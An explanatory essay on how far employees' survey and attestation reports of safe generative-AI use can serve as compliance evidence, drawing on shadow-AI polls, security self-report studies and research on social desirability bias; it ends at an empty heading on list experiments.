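# How far employees' reports of safe AI use can be trusted as governance evidence

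## What a report of safe AI use is asked to prove

Organisations that let their staff use generative AI (chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the writing and coding tools built on similar models) often set rules for it. Staff may use only certain tools, must keep confidential data out of what they type, should check the output, and may have to say when AI helped. Asking staff is the cheapest way to find out whether they follow these rules. Their answers are self-reports, which are people's own accounts of what they did, given in a survey, an interview or a signed form. Compliance teams total the answers and pass the results to boards, auditors, clients and regulators as evidence that the rules are working.

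Surveys of shadow AI, the use at work of AI tools the employer has not permitted, can produce very different totals. In spring 2026 the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 25,000 UK workers. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that almost one in ten had turned to AI tools that were banned at their workplace or that their employer "would disapprove of". The same spring, Wakefield Research surveyed 1,250 office workers for PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations. About two-thirds had used AI tools at work "even though they believed they were not allowed under company policies", according to PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026).

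### Where the gap comes from

Part of the difference comes from the surveys' different bases. Deloitte's one in ten is a share of all workers, only 63% of whom had ever used generative AI for work, so it is about 15% of AI users. PagerDuty's 66% is already a share of people who had used AI for work, and *63% of UK Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services* (2026) gives a British figure of 63% on the same base. The gap left to explain is between 15% and 63%.

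The two pollsters also questioned different people. PagerDuty surveyed only office staff outside IT, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, and 92% of its British respondents believed their employer had AI policies. In the wider workforce, by contrast, Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed* (2026) reports that 60% of 2,900 full-time UK workers said their employer had no AI guidelines or were unsure. People who know of no rule will rarely believe they are breaking one. Even if every rule-breaker in Deloitte's survey came from the 40% who do know of guidelines, and AI use were equally common in both groups, the rate among AI users with rules would be just under 40%, still well below 63%.

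The wording should narrow the gap further, since "would disapprove of" is looser than "not allowed" and should catch more people. Deloitte's survey gives 10%, 14% or 20% from one set of respondents, depending on the question. TechRadar's *‘Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up’* reports that nearly a third of generative AI users were using it without their employer's knowledge, which is about 20% of all workers. EconoTimes' *Deloitte Estimates UK Workers Spend £1 Billion a Year* describes a weighted group of 3,562 people, 14% of the sample, who paid for a tool themselves or used one that might not be approved.

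The PagerDuty answers themselves are still open to doubt. Of those who said they had used disallowed tools, 48% also said they had faced formal consequences such as a warning or disciplinary action. That would mean nearly a third of all AI-using office staff at large companies have been through a formal process over AI, which is hard to believe. In the Bloomberg story, Ailie Murray, an employment lawyer at Travers Smith, called it "early days" for employers' concern about unauthorised use, and a single dismissal by Gloucestershire Police was news. Some respondents probably answered carelessly, or read "not allowed" and "consequences" very loosely.

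Both sponsors have something to sell. PagerDuty's (2026) press release quotes its chief technology officer advising executives to redirect staff enthusiasm "into proven platforms that offer governance and automation at scale". Deloitte sells advice on the same problem, and *South West Gen AI Survey 2026 Deloitte* (Williams, 2026) uses the findings to invite companies to an event on AI investment and risk. Commercial interests don't make the answers false, but they can influence which questions are asked and which results are headlined. They also don't push results in only one direction. A different Deloitte survey (2025) reported that 43% of workers with generative AI available at work used unapproved tools. The one-in-ten figure looks like a minimum for UK workers generally, and the 66% figure is too doubtful to use as a rate for any group.

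### What staff report on, and in what form

A precaution is a specific act that makes AI use safer. The table sets the usual ones beside what PagerDuty's respondents admitted.

| Precaution | Admitted breaches |
|---|---|
| Use only approved tools | 66% of those who had used AI for work had used tools they believed were not allowed |
| Keep customer data out of public AI tools | 34% had entered some |
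| Keep financial information and confidential documents out | 31% for each |
| Work on company devices | 50% had used a personal device for AI work |
| Say when AI helped | 38% had shared AI-assisted work without saying so |
| Check the output before using it | No figure |

All of these figures come from "have you ever" questions, so an employee who pasted one customer's name into an AI tool in 2023 counts the same as one who does it every afternoon.

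Employers collect such answers in several ways. In an anonymous survey, staff have less to fear from honesty because nobody can trace an answer to a person, but nobody can check the answer against that person's records either. A named survey allows the check, but staff answer less candidly because of social desirability bias, the tendency to answer in the way that looks good. An attestation is a signed or ticked statement, made by name, that a rule has been followed. One box often covers a whole policy, and a 99% completion rate shows only that 99% of the statements were signed or ticked. In a manager's return, a team leader reports how the team behaves, but a manager who never sees the team's prompts can give only an impression.

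### From the questionnaire to the board paper

PagerDuty's 66% is a useful figure to trace because so many people have repeated it. In the body of the report, it describes what people who have ever used AI for work believed about company policy. The report's title omits both conditions. The press release restores the reference to belief but attributes the figure to "office professionals". PagerDuty's blog post, *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026), attributes it to one of these groups near the top and to the other further down.

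Journalists then changed the verbs. TechRadar's *'Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability'* says the workers "knew" the tools were not permitted. The headline of Udinmwen's (2026) *'Intentionally hide using AI'* says they are "secretly using banned AI tools", although the secrecy comes from a separate question about why people would hide their use. Later, IT Brew's *Shadow AI still a problem* says 66% of office professionals "are misusing tools at work", in the present tense.

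The last step is invented, but will be familiar to anyone who has sat on a risk committee. A risk manager's staff survey puts unapproved use at 12%. The quarterly board paper lists that figure beside an "industry benchmark" of 66%, and the directors conclude that their company is five times better than its peers. Nobody has lied, but the figures are not comparable, because the 12% is a share of all staff over the past month and the 66% is a share of AI users at large companies over their whole working lives.

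Leaving out the group a percentage is based on distorts some figures more than others. In PagerDuty's sample, 88% of all respondents had shared work information with a public AI tool, so that group includes nearly everyone and omitting it changes the figure by perhaps eight points. In Deloitte's figure for hidden AI use, the same omission turns about 20% of workers into 31%. IT之家's *德勤调研：英国六分之一员工自掏腰包购买AI工具用于工作* (2026), a Chinese relay of a Reuters story, makes this error.

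### Random error and bias

Random error makes a survey's result a little too high or too low, depending on who happens to be sampled. For a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At *p* = 50%, that is about 6.2 percentage points for 250 people, 2.8 for PagerDuty's 1,250 and 0.6 for Deloitte's 25,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

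Bias is error in a consistent direction. If half the people who break a rule deny it, the survey result will be half the true rate, whether the sample is 250 people or 25,000. A survey's margin of error does not account for this. PagerDuty's notes define its margin as the difference between the survey's result and the one that interviewing everyone in the population would have produced, but those interviews would have the same bias. The margin also assumes a random sample, whereas Wakefield's respondents were people who accepted an email invitation.

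When a yes-or-no question asks about a rare act, random error can also create systematic error. If 20 of 1,000 employees broke a rule and carelessness flips 4% of all answers at random, about 39 of the 980 who didn't break it will say yes, along with about 19 of the 20 who did. The survey will then count 58 rule-breakers, nearly three times the true number, even though nobody concealed anything.

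### Four claims and the accuracy each needs

A figure in a board paper may support a claim about the level of compliance, about change over time, about a difference between teams, or about what one named person did. The same data can be good enough for one of these claims and useless for another.

Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 staff put client data into a public chatbot last quarter, and half of them admit it in a survey. The survey question then has a sensitivity of 50%, which is the share of people who broke the rule and say so. If nobody who kept the rule confesses by mistake, the survey shows 15%. As an estimate of how many staff broke the rule, that is half the true figure, and a client relying on it would be badly misled.

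A survey can measure change correctly even when people underreport breaches, as long as the share who admit them stays the same. If the true rate falls from 30% to 20% in a year and half admit it both times, the survey result falls from 15% to 10%, and the company can correctly say that breaches fell by a third. But if the company publicly disciplined someone in between and only a third now admit it, an unchanged 30% would also show up as 10%. The question and the unit being counted have to stay the same too. IFSC.ie's *Nearly two thirds (65%) of employees use free external GenAI in work* says the number of companies encouraging generative AI nearly doubled, but the underlying survey counted respondents (24% and later 46%), and a policy change at one large employer could change many of their answers. These conditions will soon matter for Deloitte, which plans to repeat its UK survey every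 six months, according to Telecompaper's *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers*.

Teams' reports are comparable only if the teams are equally honest and equally aware of the rules. In PagerDuty's survey, 72% of AI users at companies with 1,500 or more employees had used tools they thought were not allowed, against 60% at smaller companies. Yet staff at the larger companies were less likely to have put customer data into public tools, 27% against 40%. Large companies may have more rules and staff who know them, though the survey can't confirm this. If so, a team fresh from training could report more breaches than an untrained team that behaves worse. Random error can also make comparisons misleading. The Australian figure in PagerDuty's *70% Australian of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services* (2026) is seven points above Britain's 63%, but with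 250 people surveyed in each country, the margin of error on the difference is nearly nine points, so the gap may be due to chance.

Averaging across employees doesn't help an employer judge one person. In the example, 850 people gave a clean answer, and 150 of them had broken the rule. An employer who treated a clean answer as clearing an individual would therefore be wrong about 18% of the time. It can also be difficult for employers to check the answers themselves. When staff use their own ChatGPT accounts on their phones, Murray told Bloomberg, "employers don't necessarily have the evidence".

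### An internal survey of eleven teams

Most surveys that reach a board are smaller and rougher than Deloitte's, and companies seldom publish them. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) is a rare published example. A private software company commissioned the study, and between July and September 2026 one staff member interviewed colleagues by video call for 10 to 30 minutes each, filling in a form as they talked. The interviews produced 98 records, 65 on a standard form used across ten teams and 33 from one team on an earlier form.

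On a scale from 0 to 5, 36 of the 65 people on the standard form rated their AI use at 4 or 5, as did 31 of the 33 people in a team that used a different form. The pooled figure is 68%, but Verì treats it as secondary because a 5 meant "Most working days" on one form and "More times / Days" on the other. Among teams on the standard form, results ranged from 1 in 5 to 5 in 7, and in a team of five a single answer changes the percentage by 20 points.

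The policy question sorted the 65 respondents into "Not aware of any policy" (41), "Aware but unclear on details" (18), and "Yes, and follows it" (6). It had no option for someone who knows the policy and ignores it, so the answers can't establish that only 9% comply or that everyone who knows the policy follows it. They do show that 59 of the 65 told a colleague they did not know the rules or were unclear on the details, which is worth a board's attention even though it is not a compliance rate. This also undermines any later attestation, since people can't vouch for following a policy they have never heard of.

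Verì acknowledges the other limits. The interviewer was an employee, which may have shaped the answers, especially on sensitive topics. The participants were whoever was available and willing, with no response rate. The interviewer made no recordings and did not return the notes to respondents for correction, and nobody checked the answers against what participants had done.

That missing comparison is a test of criterion validity, which is how closely a measure agrees with a better measure of the same thing. The better measure might be a log (a record made automatically by a device, network or AI service), an examination of finished work, or a staged situation that shows what people do. It has to cover the same people, the same act and the same period, so two similar percentages from different places are not enough. Cyberhaven, a data security firm that tracks data movements at hundreds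 of companies, found that a third of employees reached AI through personal accounts. This does not confirm Deloitte's 31%, because using a personal account is not the same as using AI without the employer's knowledge, and Deloitte's percentage is of AI users in one country.

Agreement between reports and records can also be good enough to support one claim but not another. If every employee reports half of their risky prompts, the survey ranks people and teams correctly but counts only half the total, so an organisation has to test the kind of agreement its claim depends on. Matching each person's answers to their records also requires names, and staff may answer differently if they know someone will match them.

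## Choosing precautions that employees can report accurately

An honest employee can still give a wrong answer. Suppose a firm asks its staff whether they put client data into a public chatbot last month, and three people who had done so say no. One pasted in an email chain to be summarized and never noticed the client's phone number in a signature. Another noticed the number but didn't know that the firm counts contact details as client data. The third pays for a chatbot subscription and took "public" to mean the free version. All three answered honestly, so promising them anonymity would not change their answers.

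Mistakes like these depend on the act and the wording at least as much as on the person, so an employer can avoid many of them by choosing what to ask about. Most of the evidence on which acts people can report accurately comes from computer security, where researchers have compared people's answers with records from their devices. These studies cover acts such as using passwords and updating software, not writing prompts, so applying their findings to AI use is an inference.

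### Six weeks of recorded behaviour

In *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?*, Wash, Rader and Fennell (2017) compared people's reports with their actual behaviour, which Verì's interviews did not do. They collected data on the security behaviour of 122 people for six weeks and surveyed the same people. For each behaviour, they tested whether people who claimed to do it more often really did it more often.

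People's answers correlated with what they actually did for only a relatively small number of behaviours, and most of those were tasks that require a specific action regularly. People did not accurately report several behaviours that the researchers considered important and had measured directly.

A correlation can also be statistically different from zero and still be weak. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that knowing someone's answer doesn't help to predict their behaviour. With 122 people, a coefficient of about 0.18 is enough to pass a single test at the usual 5% threshold, but at that level the answers account for only about 3% of the variation in what people did. A behaviour could therefore join the successful group even if the answers were useless for judging any one person. The sample is also too small to detect weak relationships reliably, so some of the behaviours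 that showed no significant correlation may have a slight real one. In either case, the answers would be of little use to someone who needs a compliance rate.

Wash and colleagues explain the result by noting that security is almost never a computer user's main task. People sit down to book a train or finish an essay, and security decisions come up along the way. In *Influencing Mental Models of Security*, a poster on their wider project, Wash and Rader (2017) give examples of such decisions, including whether to click a suspicious link or install an update. Their subjects were home computer users, and the logs came from the users' own machines.

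Unlike checking a link or installing an update, using AI is often part of an employee's main task. Someone who spent an afternoon drafting a tender with a chatbot will probably remember using it. Taking a precaution is still a side task, though. Changing a client's name to "Company A", for example, takes a few seconds in the middle of other work. If the security findings also apply to AI, employees should report which AI tools they used more accurately than which precautions they took.

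### Stated intentions and installation dates

Installing a software update is an especially clear-cut security action, and the computer records when it happens. Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Asking for a Friend*, compared 517,932 of these records with 2,092 survey responses. The records came from American computers running the home version of Symantec's security software and covered eleven updates to Adobe Flash, Adobe Reader, Opera and Firefox, released between 2009 and 2012. In 2018, the researchers showed each respondent an image of one of the original update messages and asked how soon, if at all, they would install the update.

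The median respondent said "within a week", but the median computer received the update within "a few weeks", defined as 7 to 30 days after its release. Some respondents were instead asked what they would tell a friend who saw this message, and their median answer was to install it immediately. People evidently knew they should update immediately, and the answers about themselves fell between that ideal and what the computers recorded.

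A more representative sample did not give more accurate answers. Most respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and their median answer was "within a week". A second group, recruited to match the US population on age, education, income and other traits, had a median answer of "immediately", which is further from the records.

The size of this gap is hard to interpret because the study did not show that anybody misreported. The respondents were not the owners of the computers, and they answered at least six years after the updates came out, describing what they would do. The two measures also start at different moments. Respondents estimated the time from when they saw the message, while the researchers counted from the release date, so a computer that stayed switched off for a fortnight is recorded as slow even if its owner installed the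 update as soon as the message appeared. The researchers also had to leave out people who never install updates. Their records covered only computers that eventually got the update, and they dropped the 202 respondents who said they would not install it. They checked whether the passage of time could explain the gap and found that updating speed had changed a little from year to year, but not in a consistent direction.

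The direction of the error is more trustworthy than its size, and is what anyone familiar with surveys would expect. A second result is less obvious and matters more for compliance questionnaires. In both datasets, people who usually updated quickly were also quicker with the particular update, but the link was much stronger in the survey. One step up the scale of general promptness multiplied the odds of a faster response by an average of 5.85 in the survey answers and 1.55 in the records. For someone starting at even odds, that would raise the chance of a faster response to 85% in the survey and 61% in the records.

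The likely reason is that people answer both questions based on the same self-image. An employee who thinks of herself as careful will say that she checks AI output, removes client names and discloses AI help, so her answers will agree with one another. Questionnaire designers often report this agreement as "reliability". It shows that the items measure the same thing, which may be her self-image.

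The survey showed none of the effects that message details had in the update records. In the records, computers were slower to install an Adobe Reader update when the message mentioned a restart (an odds ratio of 0.53). Flash messages that mentioned only security had more than three times the odds of a faster installation than those that also mentioned new features or stability. Some survey respondents gave reasons that contradicted the message they were shown, such as wanting new features when the message had listed none. When Redmiles and colleagues removed these respondents, leaving 981, the survey showed a link between frequent crashes and slower updating that was also in the records, but it still showed no effect of the message details.

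An employer should therefore be wary of questions about why staff did something or what they saw on the screen. Many people will say that a warning banner made them stop and think, whether or not the tool displayed one. Scenario questions in AI training ("A chatbot gives you a legal citation. What do you do next?") have the same weakness as the update survey, because they record what staff intend to do. They can still show whether staff know the rule, as the advice to a friend did.

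### What a good questionnaire can predict

The best evidence in favour of questionnaires comes from the Security Behavior Intentions Scale (SeBIS), which has 16 items on alertness to risks, passwords, software updates and locking devices. Egelman, Harbach and Peer (2016), in *Behavior Ever Follows Intention?*, ran three experiments and found that scores in each of the four areas correlated with a matching behaviour. People who scored high on alertness were better at spotting a phishing website, and those who scored high on the password items created passwords that were harder to crack. Scores on updates and locking correlated with applying updates and using a phone's lock screen.

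The apparent contradiction with Wash and colleagues, who published a year later, arises because the two studies measured different things. Asking people to identify a phishing site or make up a password focuses their attention on security, so it shows what they can do when they are trying. Six weeks of records show what people did while busy with something else, which is what an AI compliance figure is supposed to describe.

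Sawaya, Lu and colleagues later tried to improve on SeBIS by asking about more security behaviors in *A High Coverage Cybersecurity Scale Predictive of User Behavior* (2024). They started with 374 pieces of published security advice and kept only those that every expert consulted had called accurate, that would reduce risk enough and that applied to most people. This left 45 items, which two rounds of testing cut to 20. They then recruited 672 more people and collected their browsing history or the technical details that a browser reveals about itself. From this data they worked out whether each person cleared their history, kept different activities in separate browsers or profiles, and ran an up-to-date operating system.

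The longer scale predicted all three behaviours better than SeBIS did, improving the area under the ROC curve by between 6.17% and 8.53%. This area is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who engages in the behaviour than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Letting people answer "not applicable" also improved the predictions. Weighting each item by its difficulty gave worse predictions than adding up the answers.

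Scales that measure attitudes have a poorer record. Faklaris, Dabbish and Hong, in *A Self-Report Measure of End-User Security Attitudes (SA-6)*, developed six statements about how people feel towards security, and scores on them correlated with people's self-reported intentions and recent behaviour. Sawaya and colleagues report that when other researchers tested SA-6 against actual behaviour, it failed to predict who would adopt a password meter or opt out of online tracking. Similarly, people who scored as deeply concerned on an older index of privacy concern were about as willing as anyone else to sell their medical records. These were hard tests, because the behaviour was some distance from the wording of the questions. An employer who asks staff whether they "take AI risks seriously" and reports the result as compliance is making the same kind of inference from general attitudes to specific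 behaviour.

Even the better scales predict exposure to malicious web pages less well than browsing records do. Sharif, Urakawa and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Impending Exposure to Malicious Content from User Behavior*, worked with the Japanese mobile operator KDDI to predict who would visit such a page. They invited 600,000 customers to take a survey, and 3.9% responded. They also had three months of mobile web traffic for 20,645 of those who gave valid answers. At least 11% of these people visited a malicious page in that time. The survey answers, which included the SeBIS items on alertness, helped to forecast exposure over longer periods, but past browsing was more important. Sawaya and colleagues, who share an author with the earlier study, estimated that SeBIS-based predictions performed about 20% worse than those based on browsing.

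The comparison is a little unfair, since browsing in May is bound to predict browsing in June well. Exposure also depends on what criminals put online, so a careful person can be unlucky. The comparison still applies to an employer who wants to know which staff are likely to paste confidential files into a chatbot next month. If the employer has last month's records, they will usually predict this better than a questionnaire. The main reason to ask people is that the records are often missing or incomplete. Staff use their own phones and accounts, and no log shows whether somebody opened a source before citing it.

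Every result in favour of SeBIS and its successor also shows only that high scorers tend to behave better than low scorers. A company could use such a scale to decide which teams to train first, but it could not tell a client that an average of 3.9 out of 5 means 78% of staff protect its data, because nobody has worked out what behaviour a score of 3.9 corresponds to.

### How employees read compliance questions

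All of these comparisons assume that respondents understood the questions as the researchers meant them. Gerdin, Kolkowska and Grönlund (2024) examined this assumption in *What goes around comes around* by interviewing 17 people in the Swedish public sector, 13 of whom worked in municipal home care. All handled classified information and had to follow a security policy. Each spent about an hour thinking aloud over survey items, explaining what they took an item to mean, which number from one to five they would choose, and why. All the items came from peer-reviewed articles.

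In many cases the employees' readings were far from the intended ones. Gerdin and colleagues sorted them into four patterns:

- In "contextualization", people fill in a vague word from their own job. The answers then vary but still fit the concept. A question about "confidential" material in AI prompts would make a payroll clerk think of salaries and a salesperson think of discounts.
- In "extension", people add something next to the intended meaning. Asked whether they check AI output for errors, some would include checking that it sounds polite.
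- In "alteration", the question turns into a different one. A respondent could read "It is important to follow the AI policy" as "Is the policy any good?" and give it a low score while following it to the letter.
- In "oscillation", people go back and forth between two reasonable answers and finally pick one. Somebody who always checks figures and never checks wording has good grounds for both a 5 and a 1 on "I check AI output". The form records one number and no trace of the hesitation.

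The AI examples are made up because the Swedish items weren't about AI. Those items asked how serious the consequences of a security problem would be and how people felt about following the rules. Employees should interpret questions about specific acts more consistently, though the study didn't test any. Seventeen interviews can't show how common each pattern is, but they do show that a sensible, experienced employee can misread a published survey item. Most companies' AI questionnaires have had much less scrutiny than the Swedish items.

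None of the studies in this group observed behaviour in a workplace. Only the Swedish study covered employees, and it didn't observe what they did. Wash and Rader describe home users, the update records came from home computers, Sharif's participants were phone customers, and Sawaya and colleagues recruited people online.

Employees' reports could be more or less accurate than those of home users. Employers write rules, run training and build some acts into forms and templates, which should make those acts easier to remember and define. They also take some decisions away from staff, as when the IT department installs all the updates. But they can punish people, which gives staff a reason to distort their answers that home users don't have. Researchers have developed scales that measure how much people distort their answers about security, but these scales deal with concealment and can't correct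 honest misunderstandings.

### Four conditions for a reportable precaution

The studies suggest four checks before putting a precaution into a questionnaire. The precaution should be a discrete act, one that a person either did or didn't do at an identifiable moment. It should be regular, because the behaviours that people in the six-week study reported with any accuracy were mostly specific, repeated actions. People must also have noticed it. The same study found that some important behaviours are not noticeable enough for people to report, and the update survey failed on details that respondents overlooked. Finally, employees must understand the precaution the same way as whoever wrote the question.

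Nobody has tested these conditions as a set on AI use, and meeting them does not guarantee a true answer. Installing an update, for example, meets all four reasonably well, but the survey answers about it were too optimistic. The conditions are mainly useful for ruling out questions that employees cannot answer accurately. The table applies them to five common precautions.

| Precaution | Discrete | Regular | Noticed | Understood |
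|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only approved tools | Yes | Yes, for frequent users | Usually, except for AI built into other software | Only if staff know the list |
| Use the company account | Yes | No, people rarely sign in | Seldom | Yes |
| Keep client data out of prompts | No | No | Not in long documents | Varies by job |
| Check output before using it | No | Yes | Partly | Varies widely |
| Say when AI helped | Yes | Only where a form requires it | Yes | Not for light editing |

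The question about approved tools is the easiest to fix. People know when they have opened ChatGPT, but they are less likely to know that the automatic notes in their meeting software come from a similar model, or that their employer has approved one version of a product and not another. Employers can instead give staff a list of products, ask which ones they used, and let the compliance team work out which were approved. Staff who have never heard of an AI policy, like most of those Verì asked about one, could then name the tools they used without having to know whether they were approved.

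Many employees will be guessing when a survey asks whether they use the company account, because they sign in once and the browser remembers them for months. It is better to ask them to open the tool and read out the account name on the screen, though this covers only one device on one day.

Keeping client data out of prompts is the most important of the five precautions for many firms, and the hardest to report because it means not doing something. To report it truthfully, an employee has to check that no prompt contained a client's details, including those in signatures, file names and the second tab of a spreadsheet. People can more easily report something they did, such as uploading a whole document. Their answers would show how many staff could have exposed client data, which is more than the number who did, and an auditor could then examine a sample of those documents.

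Employees check AI output regularly enough to report it accurately, but "checking" can mean anything from a quick skim to recalculating every figure, so two employees who do very different things will both say yes. The question needs to name a specific step, and one wording for the whole company will not measure much because the right step depends on the work. Researchers should be asked whether they opened the cited sources, accountants whether they compared totals with the original ledger, and programmers whether they ran the tests.

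Disclosure can become the precaution that employees report most accurately if the employer makes it a standard part of the work. When employees decide for themselves whether to mention AI, some will think a grammar check doesn't need mentioning, and PagerDuty's 38% who had shared AI-assisted work without saying so may include people who think this way. If the cover sheet of every report has a field for AI help, with a line explaining what counts, disclosure becomes routine and clearly defined. The employer can also compare the completed cover sheets with the survey answers.

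The conditions fail for different reasons, so they need different remedies. Rewording a question can make it easier to understand and can replace a vague act with a discrete one, but it can't help people remember something they never noticed. In that case, an employer has to change the task, as with the cover sheet, or find out by some means other than asking.

### Replacing "I use AI responsibly"

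Many questionnaires include a statement like "I use AI responsibly", with five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This statement fails every condition. Employees who agree may mean that they follow the policy, that they hardly ever use AI, or that they use it constantly and nothing has gone wrong yet. Almost nobody considers their own conduct irresponsible, so nearly everyone will agree, and the results reported to the board will look excellent.

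An employer could ask these questions in its place:

1. In the last seven days, did you use any AI tool for work? (Yes / No / Not sure)
2. Which of these did you use? (A list of products by name, including AI features in office and meeting software, with space to add others)
3. Did you paste or upload a whole document, email chain or spreadsheet into any of them? (Yes / No / Not sure)
4. Think of the last piece of work you sent to someone that contained text from an AI tool. Did you open the sources it cited? (All / Some / None / It cited no sources / I sent no such work)
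5. Did that piece of work say that AI had helped? (Yes / No / Not sure / I sent no such work)
6. A new colleague asks whether she may paste a client's email into the free version of ChatGPT. What do you tell her? (Yes / No / It depends / I don't know)

The words "responsible", "approved" and "policy" do not appear in the questions. Respondents report what they did, and the employer compares their answers with the rules. The sixth question instead tests whether staff know the rule. It uses the advice-to-a-friend approach from the update survey, where answers were closer to the ideal than to actual behaviour, so a correct answer should not count as evidence of compliance. The seven-day period is a placeholder, because the right length depends on how quickly people forget the act.

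The scoring of "not applicable" and "not sure" answers can change the result more than it might seem. Sawaya and colleagues scored "not applicable" as "never", which made sense for a scale of general security habits but would be a mistake for AI precautions. Take a company of 1,000 people in which 400 don't use AI, and 480 of the 600 who do use it check their output. Counting the non-users as people who never check gives a compliance rate of 48%. Counting them as compliant gives 88%. Leaving them out gives 80%, which is the share of AI users who check. "Not sure" answers should also be reported separately, because they can show that a question doesn't work, for example if a third of staff are not sure whether they uploaded a whole document.

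Employees can more easily remember whether they checked their last piece of work than how often they check, but asking about the last piece measures the share of people who check rather than the share of documents checked. Suppose 150 light users each send one AI-assisted document a week and always open the sources, while 50 heavy users each send 20 and never do. In the survey, 75% of users would say they checked their latest document, but only 13% of the 1,150 documents sent that week were checked. Clients who receive the documents care about the second figure. Also asking how many such documents each person sent can bring the estimate closer to that figure, although people report counts less reliably than a single recent event.

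Testing the questions on a few people takes very little effort. Redmiles and colleagues interviewed people one at a time as they thought aloud over a draft, revised it after each session, and stopped after six interviews, when no new confusion came up. An employer can do the same with half a dozen staff from different departments, including at least one who rarely uses AI and one who uses it all day. It helps to ask them what they think each question means before asking for their answer. The testing has to come before the first full survey, since the wording should stay the same after that.

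## Estimating how much employees conceal

Better questions don't help when an employee understands what she is asked, remembers what she did and would rather not say. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on such answers and finds three motives behind them. The first is avoiding material consequences, since someone who pasted a client's contract into a free chatbot may expect a warning or worse. The second is social image, since she may be sure nobody will punish her and still not want her manager to think her careless. The third is self-image. Even on an anonymous form, she may tick "no" because she doesn't think of herself as someone who does that sort of thing. Any of these motives can cause social desirability bias, and a promise of anonymity does little about self-image.

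Bursztyn and colleagues estimate the size of the bias from studies that have both people's answers and records of what they did. Among Ugandan firms that had evaded tax, 85% denied it, so the question had a sensitivity of 15%. Admissions of social security fraud, and of cheating in some experiments, also came to less than half the true number. The bias was much smaller when Norwegians were asked whether they had voted, and their answers matched the official record 96% of the time. Most of the errors made respondents look better. People often denied frowned-upon things they had done but seldom confessed to ones they hadn't, whereas carelessness would have produced false confessions too.

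How people are asked also affects their answers. In one Norwegian experiment, over-reporting of voting was 4.2% among people interviewed by phone and 2.8% among those who filled in a web form. Verì's video interviews, conducted by a colleague, may have had a similar effect.

The review covers crime, money, education, health, honesty and voting, but not compliance with an employer's rules. An admission about AI at work could be as easy as one about not voting or as hard as one about tax.

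### Hiding AI use and exaggerating it

Employees asked about a precaution can usually tell which answer will make them look good, since admitting to leaking client data would not. Whether using AI at all makes them look good depends on who is asking.

Some people hide their AI use. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of knowledge workers, describes participants who hid it from colleagues who might judge them, even when they could see that many others used AI. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), one respondent "would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools", and others would tell colleagues but not clients. According to University of Economics – Varna's *The Hidden Cost of Disclosure*, a summary of research by Vetter and colleagues at several institutions, students who disclosed their AI use were more likely to face accusations than students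 who hid it.

People can underreport their AI use without lying. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues this about academic authors, who have to decide what "substantial AI assistance" means and have a reason to read it narrowly. An author who worked out an argument in a long conversation with a chatbot and then rewrote the draft may come to see the conversation as preparation and not disclose it. A consultant who got the structure of a client report from ChatGPT could reason the same way.

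In other workplaces, employees are under pressure to use AI. In Chicago Booth Review's podcast episode *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), the host suggested that employees might over-report their use because most employers now want staff to use AI. The economist Alex Imas agreed, saying that an employee who is encouraged to use it but doesn't, perhaps for lack of skill or out of concern for the environment, "would over-report" their use. Colleagues' enthusiasm for AI can also discourage people from reporting failures. A lecturer quoted in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* would not tell colleagues who "are in love with AI" about a failed experiment with it.

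Both pressures can operate in one company, and their effects may cancel out in the total. Suppose 40 of 100 lawyers use AI and 20 admit it, while 70 of 100 marketers use it and 90 say they do. The reported total of 110 users out of 200 is correct, but each department's figure is off by 20 percentage points.

Exaggerated use also inflates compliance rates. If 300 of 500 real users check the output, the compliance rate is 60%. If another 100 people falsely claim to use AI and check its output, the surveyed rate rises to 400 out of 600, or 67%. An employer therefore has to find out which answer each group of staff thinks management wants before deciding how to correct for concealment. Asking half a dozen people in each department would be a start.

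### Asking people about their peers

People who won't admit to something may still say that others do it. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, used this to look for concealment in an anonymous survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. About 60% said they used AI, and about 90% said the average student did. The most common answer about their own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer about other students was four to five days.

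The researchers then asked 98 undergraduates to explain the gap. They mostly pointed to shame, saying that admitting to AI use was like admitting that you were "lazy" or couldn't do the coursework on your own. One thought students feared expulsion. Imas concluded on the podcast that the true figure was close to 90%, adding that he sees ChatGPT open on laptops all over his classroom. But he said nobody could be certain without records of what students did.

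The researchers acknowledge a rival explanation. As The Hechinger Report explains, students may overestimate their peers' use because AI is so visible on campus, just as they tend to overestimate how much other students drink. One of the 98 proposed this, writing that a small group relies on AI for coursework and leads everybody else to assume that most people do. The 98 were also guessing about other people, so their explanations can't settle the matter.

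Another problem with the yes-or-no question is that a student who says the average student uses AI is not estimating a percentage, though the University of Chicago's account of the study treats the 60% and the 90% as two estimates of the same statistic. If 60% of students used AI and everybody knew it, all of them could truthfully say that the average student uses it, and the survey would show a 40-point gap without anyone having concealed anything. This doesn't explain the gap in frequency, which is better evidence that some answers are inaccurate. The survey can't show whether students understated their own use or overstated other students' use.

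An employer who copies the method should avoid asking "Do you know anyone who has pasted client data into a chatbot?", because if one member of a team of ten has done it and the other nine know, 90% of the team will say yes. Bursztyn and colleagues advise naming a group that respondents know well and keeping it the same throughout. Answers to "Of the five people you work with most, how many pasted a client document into an AI tool last week?" could at least be turned into a rate. Even so, staff see little of what happens on each other's screens, and several people will count the same colleague if that person's lapse became office gossip.

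### How a list experiment works

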